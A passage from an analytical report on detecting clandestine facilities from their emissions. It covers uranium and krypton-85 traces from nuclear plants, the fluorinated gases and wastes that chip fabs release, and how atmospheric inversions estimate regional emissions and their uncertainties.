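Kemp calls Metropolis "notoriously leaky" and thinks it may be the best guide to a plant in a developing country, but its release rate is only about one-fifteenth of the one he assumed in 2008. The French plant carries out only the last step, turning uranium tetrafluoride into UF6, while the other two also process oxides. Some of the uranium those two release may never have been UF6, so it would not turn into the molecule analysts were looking for.

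An accident would be far easier to detect. In Kemp's model, a spill of 200 kilograms of UF6 left a thousandth of a microgram per cubic metre 400 to 800 kilometres away after six days, about 10,000 times the routine level. But inspectors can't count on an accident happening. At the Sequoyah Fuels plant in Oklahoma, one cylinder out of about 11,600 lost its entire contents, and the hidden plant would fill only about one cylinder a year. Inexperienced operators would presumably have more accidents, and most American plants have had at least one, so Kemp did not trust any estimate of the odds.

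By the same model, dust from the centrifuge plant itself is very unlikely to be caught at this distance. Its release of sixty milligrams a year is about a fifty-thousandth of what he assumed for conversion. If it were all one-micrometre particles, there would be roughly one for every 1.5 million cubic metres of air at 200 to 300 kilometres. A sampler drawing in 1,000 cubic metres a day would catch one about every four years. Smaller particles would be more numerous but harder to use. One a tenth as wide contains only about 6.5 million uranium atoms, and in 1995 laboratories needed about 5 billion to measure the full isotopic composition.

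A rough plume estimate gives one particle every few days at two or three kilometres downwind. This is at least consistent with samplers having had some success at a few kilometres.

### How many stations?

Suppose that a station can detect a plant up to a distance R, and that inspectors place stations at the corners of squares whose diagonal is also R. Wherever the plant is, the four stations around it are then within range, whichever way the wind blows. Each square covers R²/2, so

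number of stations ≈ 2 × area of the country / R²

Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres. Monitoring all of it would take about 330 stations with a range of 100 kilometres, or about 33,000 with a range of 10 kilometres. A narrow plume could still pass between them undetected.

Laboratory work would probably be the main expense. Changing the filters at 330 stations every two weeks would produce about 8,600 samples a year. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the most accurate common method of measuring uranium isotopes could cost several thousand dollars per sample. At $3,000 each, this would come to about $26 million a year in 1995 prices, excluding equipment and staff. Cheap screening could reduce that a lot, but Kemp's figures give no reason to think that a range of 100 kilometres is realistic for centrifuges. With 33,000 stations, the laboratory bill would be about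 $2.6 billion a year.

The IAEA and six member states studied the problem for three years in the late 1990s and concluded that air offered a better chance of detection per sample than water, soil or vegetation. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) summarises their other findings. Centrifuge enrichment was the hardest to detect of the activities they considered. They stressed that their results relied heavily on uncertain assumptions. The cost could be very high, and would depend on the type of plant, the area to cover and how many misses and false alarms the inspectors could tolerate. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities in Environmental Monitoring* also warned of "exorbitant costs" for monitoring large areas.

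After 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access everywhere in Iraq, which made conditions about as favourable as they could hope for. The IAEA still did not maintain air stations because of the expense. It sampled water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 places along the rivers every two years. IAEA staff thought this gave a high probability of detecting significant plutonium production, which leaves much more material in water than enrichment does.

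### Krypton from plutonium plants

Extracting plutonium also releases a much more useful trace into the air. Operators chop up spent reactor fuel and dissolve it in acid, a process known as reprocessing. This frees krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.7 years that hardly reacts with anything and does not settle as dust. *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* (Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker, 2015) puts the release at 16 terabecquerels or more per kilogram of plutonium, where one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a first bomb, and separating that much releases at least 128 terabecquerels. That is only about nine grams of gas, but instruments can measure it by its radioactivity after it has spread over a large area.

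Weekly air samples taken around the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in Germany between 1985 and 1988 show that detection becomes less likely with distance. When the plant separated 4 kilograms of plutonium in a week, the samples revealed it about 70% of the time at 5 kilometres, 40% at 39 kilometres and 15% at 130 kilometres. No one has reported comparable results for a centrifuge plant.

But lawful reprocessing plants also release krypton-85. Decades of reprocessing had raised the Northern Hemisphere's background to about 1.5 becquerels per cubic metre by 2006. *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, which used measurements from Tsukuba in Japan, recommended a detection limit of at least 0.14 becquerels per cubic metre, nearly a tenth of that background. The background is hard to account for because it fluctuates as plumes from working plants drift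 past. Schoeppner and colleagues estimated that in 2010 the French plant at La Hague released as much krypton-85 every five hours as a hidden plant would in separating enough plutonium for one bomb.

In simulations of a hidden reprocessing plant in South America, where the background is low and steady, krypton levels rose by at least 10% over about 175,000 square kilometres. In central France, the extra krypton was undetectable. On the Great Plains of North America, it would probably have been undetectable even with no known reprocessing plant nearby, because strong, steady winds diluted it. Known plants already caused krypton levels to vary by more than 10% over about 40% of the world's land. Britain's Sellafield plant has since stopped reprocessing, but La Hague, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total in 2010, is still running.

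For the South American plant, the chance that at least one of n random air samples would land in the affected area is

p = 1 − (1 − a/A)ⁿ

where a is the affected area and A is the area searched. If inspectors searched all the land on Earth, 1,000 samples would give a 69% chance and 100 samples only 11%. A report from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, IPFM (2018), sounds much more hopeful. It estimated that about 50 random samples over 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of China, could reveal significant secret reprocessing in the time it takes to separate one bomb's worth. Most of the difference comes from the smaller search area. Putting 10 million square kilometres and 50 samples into the formula gives a 59% chance for the same South American plume.

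Small plants are harder to detect. *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* concluded that, against today's background, only plants separating a bomb's worth or more each week could be detected with a feasible effort. A state that wanted one or two bombs a year could work far more slowly than that.

It could also try to trap the gas by adsorbing it on charcoal or freezing it out of the exhaust. The Office of Technology Assessment considered both methods difficult and imperfect. Schoeppner and colleagues would like lawful plants to capture their krypton, which would let the background decay and make secret plants easier to find. If that doesn't happen, they want operators to declare their emissions daily so that analysts could subtract the known plumes. According to the Federal Foreign Office, operators have been reluctant to release such data.

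Krypton-85 can therefore be detected from farther away than uranium dust, but it is hard to trace to a particular plant. A chip fab's fluorinated gases are likely to be just as hard to trace to a particular fab.

### What may inspectors sample?

The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board adopted in 1997, has very different rules for sampling at one place and sampling across a region. Under Article 5, the IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at any location it names in the country and in the immediate vicinity. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means. Inspectors take samples first, and if the results do not settle the question, they may also look around and measure radiation.

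Article 9 covers wide-area sampling, in which the IAEA collects samples at a set of locations it names to draw conclusions about a whole region. The IAEA may not ask for this until its board has approved the technique and its procedures, and it must also consult the state. According to the Federal Foreign Office, the IAEA was not using wide-area sampling as of April 2021 and would still have needed the board's approval. The river sampling in Iraq took place under the Security Council's mandate instead.

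Even supporters of inspections have been wary of wide-area sampling. The US Code's *Environmental Sampling* subchapter, which Congress passed in 2006, restricts it in the United States on national security grounds. The subchapter also requires that Congress be told which methods the board has approved and how well they can identify nuclear activities.

The technology has improved since the 1990s. Drones can carry samplers to places without a station, and their routes are harder for a cheating state to predict. With better weather models, inspectors can trace an unusual sample back towards its possible sources or decide where to sample next. Physicists have been developing a detector that traps single krypton atoms, which would allow much smaller air samples. Schoeppner and colleagues hoped to use it on samples collected by aircraft or drones, without building a fixed network.

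These advances help more with detecting krypton, where the main task is to separate one plume from many others, than with detecting centrifuge plants that release milligrams a year. Lasers that identify gases in a plume from a distance also generally cannot distinguish the isotopes of heavy elements such as uranium. A drone might still collect a useful particle close to a suspected centrifuge plant.

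## What gases and wastes leave a chip fab?

A large fab feeds more than a hundred tonnes of fluorinated gas through its machines each year, and some of it comes out unreacted. By comparison, a hidden centrifuge plant might accidentally lose 60 milligrams of uranium a year. The amount of fluorinated gas that reaches the air depends mostly on which step used it and whether the operator destroys what is left.

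### Cleaning and etching

A deposition machine coats its own walls as well as the wafer, and flakes of that coating would ruin later chips. Fabs therefore have to keep cleaning the chambers, and they now mostly use nitrogen trifluoride (NF3). In remote plasma cleaning, the usual method, an electrical discharge in a separate vessel splits the NF3, and the freed fluorine atoms flow into the chamber. There they turn the deposit into a gas that a pump can remove. For a film of silicon dioxide the reaction is

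SiO2 + 4F → SiF4 + O2

Very little NF3 remains after this. But some of the fluorine reacts with carbon in the deposits to form carbon tetrafluoride (CF4), which lasts about 50,000 years in the atmosphere. According to Semiconductor Digest, this is one of two sources of CF4 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) added when it refined its guidelines for estimating emissions in 2019. The other is certain exhaust treatment equipment, where leftover fluorine can react with the fuel in a burner.

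Etching wastes more of the gas. The exhaust also differs from the gas that went in, according to a review of Intel's fabs near Portland published with the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *Air Contaminant Discharge Permit*. The machine pumps the air out of a chamber, lets in a fluorine compound and creates a plasma, which breaks the molecules apart. The freed fluorine removes material from the wafer wherever the printed mask leaves it bare. When the plasma stops, the fragments recombine, partly into new molecules. Fabs etch with several gases, including CF4, C2F6, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), trifluoromethane (CHF3) and some NF3, and CF4 forms as a by-product of most of the others.

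Fabs also lose fluorinated liquids that control the temperature of the machines. These liquids evaporate or leak, so they do not pass through the equipment that treats process exhaust. One New York fab lost about 4.7 tonnes of them in 2024, nearly fourteen times its NF3 emissions.

### From gas used to gas emitted

The standard way to estimate emissions of each gas is to take the amount used, subtract what the process consumes and what abatement destroys, and add any that forms as a by-product of other gases.

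The amount of each by-product emitted equals the amount of gas used multiplied by a formation factor, minus the amount that abatement destroys. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its factors in April 2024, five years after the IPCC revised its own. For fabs with 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all leading-edge fabs use, eCFR's *Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98* lists the share of each gas that remains unreacted and how much CF4 the gas forms. J. J. Keller's *Table I-16 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024) reproduces the destruction rates that fabs may assume for suitable, well-maintained abatement equipment.

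| Gas and step | Share leaving unreacted | CF4 formed per tonne used | Share of the gas that abatement destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3, remote plasma cleaning | 1.8% | 37 kg | 96% |
| NF3, plasma inside the deposition chamber | 20% | 37 kg | 96% |
| NF3, etching | 16% | 44 kg | 96% |
| CF4, etching | 65% | – | 87% |
| C2F6, etching | 80% | 210 kg | 98% |
| SF6, etching | 30% | 33 kg | 95% |

The abatement equipment usually consists of small burners or plasma units next to the etching machines, which break the gases down into carbon dioxide, hydrogen fluoride and other fluorides. Scrubbers then wash the products out with water. CF4 is the hardest of the gases in the table to destroy.

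Abatement equipment cuts emissions only while it is running. Micron's *PSD/NNSR Air Permit Application 2 for the Proposed Air Permit Project* (2025), for a planned memory-chip site in New York, commits the company to tracking when each unit runs and normally to assuming that a unit destroys no gas when it is off while the machine it serves is working. Even short outages add a lot to emissions when the equipment is efficient. If a unit destroys 99% of the gas, one hour with it off releases as much as 100 hours with it on, and being off for 1% of the time roughly doubles the year's emissions. A state hiding a fab would therefore need abatement that is reliable as well as efficient.

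The emission factors are averages, and they can change substantially. EPA's earlier factor for CF4 from remote plasma cleaning was 75 kilograms per tonne of NF3, about twice the current one. The Oregon regulator notes that Intel's processes and tools change significantly about every two years. The industry has also disputed how much CF4 forms in burners. In its *comments on EPA revisions to Subpart I of the GHG Reporting Rule* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked EPA to drop the calculation of these emissions, arguing that the data had not been peer reviewed and rested on assumptions. EPA kept a version of the calculation. Under the eCFR text, a fab that buys certain fuel-burning units from 2025 onwards must either calculate the CF4 or certify that less than 0.1% of the fluorine turns into CF4.

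Inventories based on factors like these may miss a lot of NF3. Guo and Fang (2024), in *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases*, compared such inventories with estimates based on the amount of gas in the atmosphere. For 2020, the atmospheric estimate of world NF3 emissions was about seven times the EPA's estimate. The gap could come from inaccurate factors, from countries and industries that the inventories leave out, or both.

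### An estimate for one fab

Companies rarely publish how much of each gas they buy, but one regulatory filing gives enough information to work it out. GlobalFoundries' *2024 GHG Summary Report Fab 8* (2025) covers a fab in Malta, New York, that processed 22,234 square metres of silicon in 2024. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 0.0707 square metres, so this was about 26,000 wafers a month. GlobalFoundries reported that the fab emitted 9.09 tonnes of CF4, 0.34 tonnes of NF3 and only 4.8 kilograms of SF6.

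These figures are calculations and not measurements, which makes it possible to run them backwards. The company attributed 6.395 tonnes of the CF4 to remote plasma cleaning with NF3. The factor that applied to the 2024 report, from EPA's *Tables to 40 CFR 98, Subpart I, Effective on January 1, 2014* (2024), was 0.075. If the fab assumed that abatement destroyed none of this CF4, then

NF3 used for cleaning = 6.395 / 0.075 ≈ 85 tonnes

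The NF3 figure supports the assumption. Under the old factor, 1.7% of the 85 tonnes, or 1.45 tonnes, leaves unreacted. Abatement at the old default rate of 88% would cut that to 0.174 tonnes, which is what the company reported for this step.

For etching, the same method gives about 28 tonnes of NF3 and half a tonne of SF6 used, and nearly 11 tonnes of CF4 in the exhaust before abatement. This assumes that every etching machine has working abatement equipment, which would bring the share of the fab's total emissions destroyed to about 71%, weighted by their effect on the climate. GlobalFoundries also reports 71%.

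Fab 8 is large and fairly modern, but GlobalFoundries stopped competing at the leading edge in 2018. More advanced chips generally need more deposition and etching, so the table below doubles Fab 8's gas use per wafer while keeping its output of 26,000 wafers a month. The doubling is a rough guess. Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues (2025), in *ForgetMeNot*, point out that advanced printing methods can reduce the number of etching steps, so the true multiple might be lower. The hypothetical fab uses about 226 tonnes of NF3 and one tonne of SF6 a year. Its emissions, by the 2024 factors, would be:

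| Gas | No abatement | Typical abatement | 99% destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | 12 tonnes a year | 0.5 tonnes | 0.12 tonnes |
| CF4 | 28 tonnes a year | 9 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes |
| SF6 | 0.3 tonnes a year | 0.015 tonnes | 0.003 tonnes |

The "typical" column, like Fab 8, counts none of the CF4 formed during cleaning as destroyed. This by-product makes up more than two-thirds of the 9 tonnes of CF4. If abatement destroyed 87% of it too, total CF4 would fall to 3.6 tonnes.

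Emissions data from a real leading-edge fab suggest that the lower figure is closer. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, reports in its *Climate-related Information of Listed Companies* that its Arizona subsidiary directly emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 28,793 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. This total covers every greenhouse gas, including carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Since a tonne of CF4 has about the same effect as 7,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the site cannot have emitted more than 3.9 tonnes of CF4 by TSMC's accounting, even if it emitted nothing else. The equivalent limit for NF3 is about 1.7 tonnes. The site may have made fewer wafers than the hypothetical fab, since 2025 was the first year TSMC included it in these figures.

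SF6 is the least certain of the three because fabs differ so much in how they use it. GlobalFoundries (2026) disclosed emissions from its Singapore fab that work out to 0.8 to 0.9 tonnes of SF6 in 2024, about 170 times as much as Fab 8 emitted. The Singapore fab also emitted about 6 tonnes of NF3.

Abatement can greatly reduce a fab's emissions even when the operator isn't trying to hide them. The four families of gas that the Singapore fab reported from etching were equivalent to about 331,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The figure for the company's Dresden fab was about 18,000 tonnes, according to a separate disclosure by GlobalFoundries (2026). Not all of this eighteenfold gap comes from abatement, because the fabs differ in output and in exactly how their emissions were calculated. But GlobalFoundries says it designed the Dresden fab for extremely low emissions, with abatement on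 nearly all the processes that use these gases.

Fabs that make more advanced chips do not necessarily emit more either. In 2025, TSMC's fab in Washington State emitted the equivalent of 51,898 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly twice as much as its Arizona fab, which makes much newer kinds of chip.

### Who else emits these gases?

All the main gases have sources other than chip fabs, some of them far larger, so half a tonne of NF3 does not by itself show that a fab is operating. The table gives Guo and Fang's world totals for NF3, CF4 and C2F6, converted to tonnes. The other totals come from *Repurposing of F-gases* (Sheldon and Crimmin, 2022).

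| Gas | World emissions, tonnes a year | Use in a chip fab | Main other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | about 4,000 (2020) | Cleaning, some etching | Display and solar-cell makers, NF3 producers |
| CF4 | about 15,000 (2020) | Etching, and a by-product | Aluminium smelters, display and solar-cell makers |
| C2F6 | about 2,200 (2020) | Etching, cleaning in older fabs | Aluminium smelters, solar-cell makers |
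| SF6 | about 9,000 (2018) | Etching | Electrical switchgear, magnesium works, display makers, SF6 producers |
| CHF3 | about 15,900 (2018) | Etching | Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical raw material |

SF6 is close to useless as a sign of chipmaking, because electric utilities and the makers of their equipment bought about 80% of the SF6 sold between 1996 and 2003, and the equipment leaks. CHF3 is no better, because refrigerant factories release thousands of tonnes of it as a by-product, while Fab 8 emitted 77 kilograms in 2024.

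NF3 is the most specific of the gases that fabs use in quantity, because its emissions come almost entirely from the electronics industry and its suppliers. Neither aluminium smelters nor switchgear emit it. The main difficulty is that display factories emit it too. The factors in J. J. Keller's *Table I-1 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024) imply that a factory making 5 million square metres of liquid-crystal displays a year would release about 6.5 tonnes of NF3, 21 tonnes of SF6 and 3 tonnes of CF4 before any abatement. Display makers' abatement also tends to destroy less of the NF3 than chipmakers' does. Under EPA's older factors, which allow for this, a display maker emits about six times as much NF3 as a chipmaker for each tonne used in remote plasma cleaning.

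The proportions of the gases reveal more about their source than any single gas does. For each tonne of NF3, Fab 8 emitted 27 tonnes of CF4 and 14 kilograms of SF6, while the display factory would emit half a tonne of CF4 and more than three tonnes of SF6. An aluminium smelter would emit CF4 and C2F6 but no NF3. NF3 with a lot of CF4 and very little SF6 is therefore most typical of a modern chip fab. This combination is much less useful as evidence in air that has mixed over a region, because a well-abated display factory and an aluminium smelter could together produce nearly the same mixture, especially if the display factory did not use SF6.

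A rarer etching gas, hexafluorobutadiene (C4F6), may be more specific to chip fabs. EPA's older tables give emission factors for its use in making chips and microscopic mechanical devices, but none for displays or solar cells. It has reactive double bonds, so it shouldn't accumulate in the atmosphere as CF4 does. However, Fab 8 emitted only 2.8 kilograms of it in 2024, and would have emitted about 90 kilograms without abatement.

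None of these gases reliably separates leading-edge production from older production. The best clue is C2F6. EPA's older tables have an emission factor for cleaning chambers with it in fabs that use 150- or 200-millimetre wafers, but not 300-millimetre wafers. A high proportion of C2F6 would therefore suggest an old fab, while a low proportion would fit a leading-edge fab but also Fab 8 and the fabs in Dresden and Singapore, none of which could make the most advanced AI chips.

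An outside observer who measured the ratio of CF4 to NF3 would learn at least as much about a fab's burners as about its chips. GlobalFoundries' *2024 GHG Summary Report Fab 9* (2025) lists emissions of 3.18 tonnes of CF4 and 1.15 tonnes of NF3 for the company's Vermont fab, which uses older technology. That is a ratio of 2.8, compared with 27 at Fab 8. But abatement alone can produce nearly as large a difference. In the hypothetical leading-edge fab, the ratio is 2.3 with no abatement and 19 with typical abatement, although the chips are the same.

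### Replacing the gases

Many chipmakers have already replaced their most conspicuous cleaning gas, C2F6, with NF3, largely for the sake of the climate. By EPA's older factors, 55% of C2F6 leaves the chamber unreacted. The figure for NF3 in remote plasma cleaning is 1.8%. In 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, the industry's international association, committed to cutting perfluorocarbon emissions to at least 10% below the 1995 level by 2010.

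NF3 is harder to replace. Its use has grown more than twentyfold in 30 years, according to *Combating Climate Change with Better Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), a press release from the physics publisher AIP. The release describes a machine-learning system that SK Specialty, the largest producer of NF3, has trained to predict the climate effects of possible substitutes. Sung-Woo Park, one of the researchers, expects chipmakers to reject any substitute that performs badly, however green it is. A government hiding a fab might accept a substitute that performs worse, as long as the fab could still make working chips.

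The obvious substitute for NF3 in cleaning is fluorine gas (F2), since fluorine atoms do the cleaning in both cases, but switching would not eliminate the signature. In the hypothetical fab, cleaning uses three-quarters of the NF3 but accounts for only about a quarter of the NF3 that leaves the machines, because etching breaks down a much smaller share of the NF3 it uses. The operator would also have to change the etching process or rely on abatement. Fluorine atoms would still react with carbon in the chamber to form CF4.

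Burners may also turn some of a fab's waste fluorine (F2) into CF4. EPA's current factors assume that half the mass of the NF3 used in remote plasma cleaning leaves the chamber as F2, which is about 85 tonnes a year for the hypothetical fab. Cleaning with F2 instead would probably raise that amount. If burners converted 0.1% of the 85 tonnes, they would produce less than 0.1 tonnes of CF4, but at 10% they would produce more than 8 tonnes, nearly as much as the fab's whole CF4 emission with typical abatement. An operator could avoid this by choosing equipment that keeps fluorine away from fuel.

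Much of the cost of switching from NF3 to F2 would be for equipment and safety. F2 is toxic and extremely reactive, so it is hard to transport in bulk, and a large fab would probably make its own by passing a current through molten fluoride salts. The fab would also have to adjust and retest its cleaning processes. Replacing the fluorine in the 171 tonnes of NF3 used for cleaning would take about 137 tonnes of F2 a year, or nearly 16 kilograms an hour.

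If a state switched to F2 to hide a chip fab, buying equipment on that scale might make it look as if it were building a uranium conversion plant. Sheldon and Crimmin note that one of the main uses of F2 is to turn uranium tetrafluoride into UF6. Nuclear export controls therefore cover fluorine cells that can make more than 250 grams an hour.

### What goes down the drain

Abatement can break up a fluorinated gas, but the fluorine still has to leave the fab. The 226 tonnes of NF3 that the hypothetical fab uses contain about 180 tonnes of fluorine. Most of it ends up as fluoride in the scrubber water, along with fluoride from the hydrofluoric acid used to clean and etch wafers. Treatment plants commonly add calcium to this water, which turns the fluoride into solid calcium fluoride. Capturing all the fluorine from the NF3 this way would produce about 370 tonnes of calcium fluoride a year.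 Better abatement therefore reduces the gas released into the air but slightly increases the waste that must be trucked away. Fluoride alone does not identify a chip fab, since aluminium smelters and fertiliser plants produce it too.

After printing a pattern, fabs wash away part of the light-sensitive layer with a developer, usually a solution of tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH). TMAH is toxic and leaves mainly in the wastewater, though a little escapes as vapour. Micron's permit application includes scrubbers to catch TMAH from storage tanks as well as from the process. Display makers use the same developer.

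Copper comes from the wiring inside the chip. Fabs plate it onto the wafer and polish off the excess, which leaves copper in the plating solution and the polishing slurry. PlainEnviro's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES FAB 8*, which compiles official data on toxic releases, lists about 2 tonnes of copper (4,500 pounds) for 2023, along with about 4 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride and 28 tonnes of ammonia. Chips made before the late 1990s generally had aluminium wiring, so copper could help rule out a very old process. But many ordinary fabs now use copper, and so do factories that make circuit boards.

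PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, are in some of the light-sensitive layers and in the anti-reflective coatings applied with them. The quantities are small, and an operator can keep at least some of the PFAS out of the drains. According to the Vermont Department of Environmental Conservation's *Hazardous Waste Facility Permit*, GlobalFoundries asked in June 2024 to change its Vermont permit so that it could collect the wastewater from one kind of anti-reflective coating separately and send it elsewhere for disposal. A secret fab could do the same, but it would need somewhere to send the waste.

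## How do air-monitoring stations estimate a region's emissions of these gases?

The wind mixes a fab's waste gases with the same gases from smelters, display factories and other fabs. An air-monitoring station measures only the concentration of each gas in the air that reaches it. Scientists combine thousands of these measurements with a model of the winds to make a "top-down" estimate of each region's emissions. Bottom-up estimates, like those for Fab 8, use industrial activity and emission factors instead.

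### Measuring parts per trillion

The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network of stations, has measured trace gases for decades. Its main instrument for fluorinated gases, the Medusa, passes air through a very cold trap that holds the trace gases while most of the nitrogen and oxygen flows past. The trap is then warmed to release the trace gases into a gas chromatograph, a long, narrow tube through which different compounds travel at different speeds. The compounds therefore reach a mass spectrometer one after another, and it identifies each by the masses of its fragments and measures how much there is.

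CF4 and NF3 are hard to trap because they boil at about −128°C. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) described the Medusa as the only instrument shown to measure NF3 in outdoor air, and reported only 20 worldwide. The one at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, takes a sample every 130 minutes, or about 4,000 a year. It analyses a standard gas before and after each sample to correct for drift.

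The results are in parts per trillion (ppt), or molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air. The world average in 2020 was about 86 ppt for CF4 and 4.9 ppt for C2F6, according to *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024). A Medusa at a station near Beijing had a precision of 0.5% for CF4 and 0.9% for C2F6, or about 0.4 ppt and 0.04 ppt. It could detect a much smaller addition of C2F6 than of CF4 because the air already contains less C2F6.

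The slow rise of the background is enough to estimate world emissions. CF4 lasts so long that almost all of it stays in the air. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of gas, and a mole of CF4 weighs 88 grams, so one ppt of CF4 amounts to

1.8 × 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹² × 88 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ grams, or about 16,000 tonnes

World emissions of about 15,000 tonnes in 2020 would have raised the background concentration by a little under 1 ppt. To learn which region emitted the gas, scientists need to measure the short peaks in concentration that appear before the gas has mixed into the background.

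### Tracing the air back

Gosan is well placed to record these peaks. It stands on a cliff about 100 kilometres south of the Korean peninsula and 500 kilometres north-east of Shanghai. Its readings stay near background levels in clean air and rise when the wind has crossed an industrial region.

Analysts first have to subtract the background, which varies with the direction the air comes from. In summer more air reaches Gosan from the south, where there is less CF4, so a background suited to northern air would be too high for it. Arnold and colleagues started from clean Atlantic air measured at Mace Head in Ireland and let their calculation adjust the background separately for air from 11 directions. Vojta, Plach and colleagues (2024), in *A global re-analysis of regionally resolved emissions and atmospheric mole fractions*, instead took the background for SF6 from a map of global concentrations,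 at the places where the air had been 50 days earlier.

The next step is to find where the air picked up the extra gas. Arnold and colleagues used NAME, a model from Britain's weather service. For each hour of measurements, it releases 5,000 imaginary particles at the station and traces them backwards through the recorded winds for 30 days. A particle that comes within 40 metres of the ground could have picked up emissions there. Adding up these contacts gives a map, called a footprint, of how strongly each place upwind could have affected that measurement. Every measurement needs its own footprint, and *Accelerating discovery across scientific disciplines through reproducible workflows with AiiDAlab* (2025) describes software that automates the work for a Swiss monitoring system.

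### Solving for the emissions

If a region doubles its emissions, it adds twice as much gas to the air downwind. The measurements and emissions are therefore related by a linear equation:

y = Hx + error

Here y is the list of measurements, each with the background subtracted, and x is the list of unknown emissions, one for each region. H is a table made from the footprints, with a row for each measurement and a column for each region. Each entry is the concentration that one unit of emissions from that region would add to that measurement. The error term covers instrument noise and mistakes in the modelled winds, which usually matter more.

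Consider an invented example with two regions, A and B, and one measurement from each of two stations. Emissions are in gigagrams (Gg) a year, where one gigagram is 1,000 tonnes. Station 1 is mostly downwind of A and station 2 mostly downwind of B:

2.6 ppt = 4A + 1B

2.3 ppt = 1A + 3B

Multiplying the top equation by three and subtracting the bottom one gives 11A = 5.5, so A emits 0.5 Gg a year and B emits 0.6.

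Now suppose that the stations are close together and receive nearly the same air:

3.8 ppt = 4A + 3B

3.0 ppt = 3A + 2.5B

The solution is the same, but it is now very sensitive to small measurement errors. If station 1 reads 4.0 ppt instead of 3.8, A becomes 1.0 and B becomes zero. The total only falls from 1.1 to 1.0, but the estimate assigns all of it to the wrong region.

Analysts guard against this with a Bayesian inversion, which also uses a prior, an estimate of the emissions made before looking at the measurements. They search for the emissions that minimise

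C = Σ (measured − predicted)² / σ² + Σ (emission − prior)² / τ²

where σ is the uncertainty of the measurements and τ is the uncertainty of the prior. A small τ keeps the answer close to the prior, and a large one leaves it mainly to the measurements.

The prior usually comes from an inventory, which would leave out any undeclared source. Suppose the inventory gives 0.8 Gg for A and nothing for B, and σ is 0.2 ppt. The true values in every row below are 0.5 Gg for A and 0.6 Gg for B.

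| Stations | Measurements | Prior | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | Station 1 reads 0.2 ppt high | None | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Close together | Station 1 reads 0.2 ppt high | None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Far apart | Exact | Wrong, τ = 0.2 Gg | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Close together | Exact | Wrong, τ = 0.2 Gg | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Close together | Exact | Wrong, τ = 2 Gg | 0.62 | 0.45 |

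Well-separated stations mostly correct the bad prior. When the stations are close together, even perfect measurements reveal almost nothing about B's emissions unless the analysts allow for the possibility that the inventory is badly wrong. Allowing for this removes most of their protection against measurement errors.

Real inversions have many more regions. A single station can still separate some of them, because the wind changes and each new measurement adds a row to H. Analysts normally have to assume that emissions stay constant for months or a year, and they merge places whose emissions they can't separate. Arnold and colleagues used about 150 areas for East Asia, the smallest covering roughly 3,300 square kilometres. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* also used data from Gosan, with grid cells ranging from half a degree across, where the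 station is most sensitive, to 12 degrees.

### How much do the regions emit?

The main regional estimates for NF3, the gas most specific to electronics, come from *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* (2024). In that paper, Liu, Sheng and colleagues combined measurements from eight AGAGE stations with GEOS-Chem, a model of the whole atmosphere. An and colleagues estimated China's emissions of the other gases using nine Chinese stations and the NAME model. They covered SF6 in a separate paper, *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations* (2024).

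| Gas and region | Earliest estimate, Gg a year | 2021, Gg a year |
|---|---|---|
| NF3, world | 1.93 ± 0.58 (2015) | 3.38 ± 0.61 |
| NF3, China including Taiwan | 0.93 ± 0.15 (2015) | 1.53 ± 0.20 |
| NF3, South Korea | 0.38 ± 0.07 (2015) | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
| CF4, mainland China | 4.7, range 4.2–5.0 (2012) | 8.3, range 7.7–8.9 |
| C2F6, mainland China | 0.74, range 0.66–0.80 (2011) | 1.32, range 1.24–1.40 |
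| SF6, mainland China | 2.6, range 2.3–2.7 (2011) | 5.1, range 4.8–5.4 |

All the ranges extend roughly one standard deviation on either side of the estimate, so the true value should fall outside them about a third of the time. East Asia accounted for about 73% of the growth in world NF3 emissions.

These uncertainties are modest for climate science but much larger than one factory's emissions. The uncertainty in China's NF3 emissions is 0.20 Gg, or 200 tonnes, a year, while the hypothetical leading-edge fab would emit only about 12 tonnes a year even with no abatement.

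The stated uncertainties may also be too small. For South Korea in 2015, Arnold and colleagues used only Gosan and estimated 0.60 ± 0.07 Gg of NF3, while Liu and colleagues estimated 0.38 ± 0.07 Gg. These ranges do not overlap. An earlier version of the Liu study, *Increase in global and East Asia Nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) emissions* (Liu, Sheng and Prinn, 2022), used six stations and estimated world emissions in 2014 at 1.73 ± 0.13 Gg. The final version used eight stations, but its uncertainty for 2015 is more than four times as large. More data should normally reduce the uncertainty, so the final version must have included different errors or calculated them differently.

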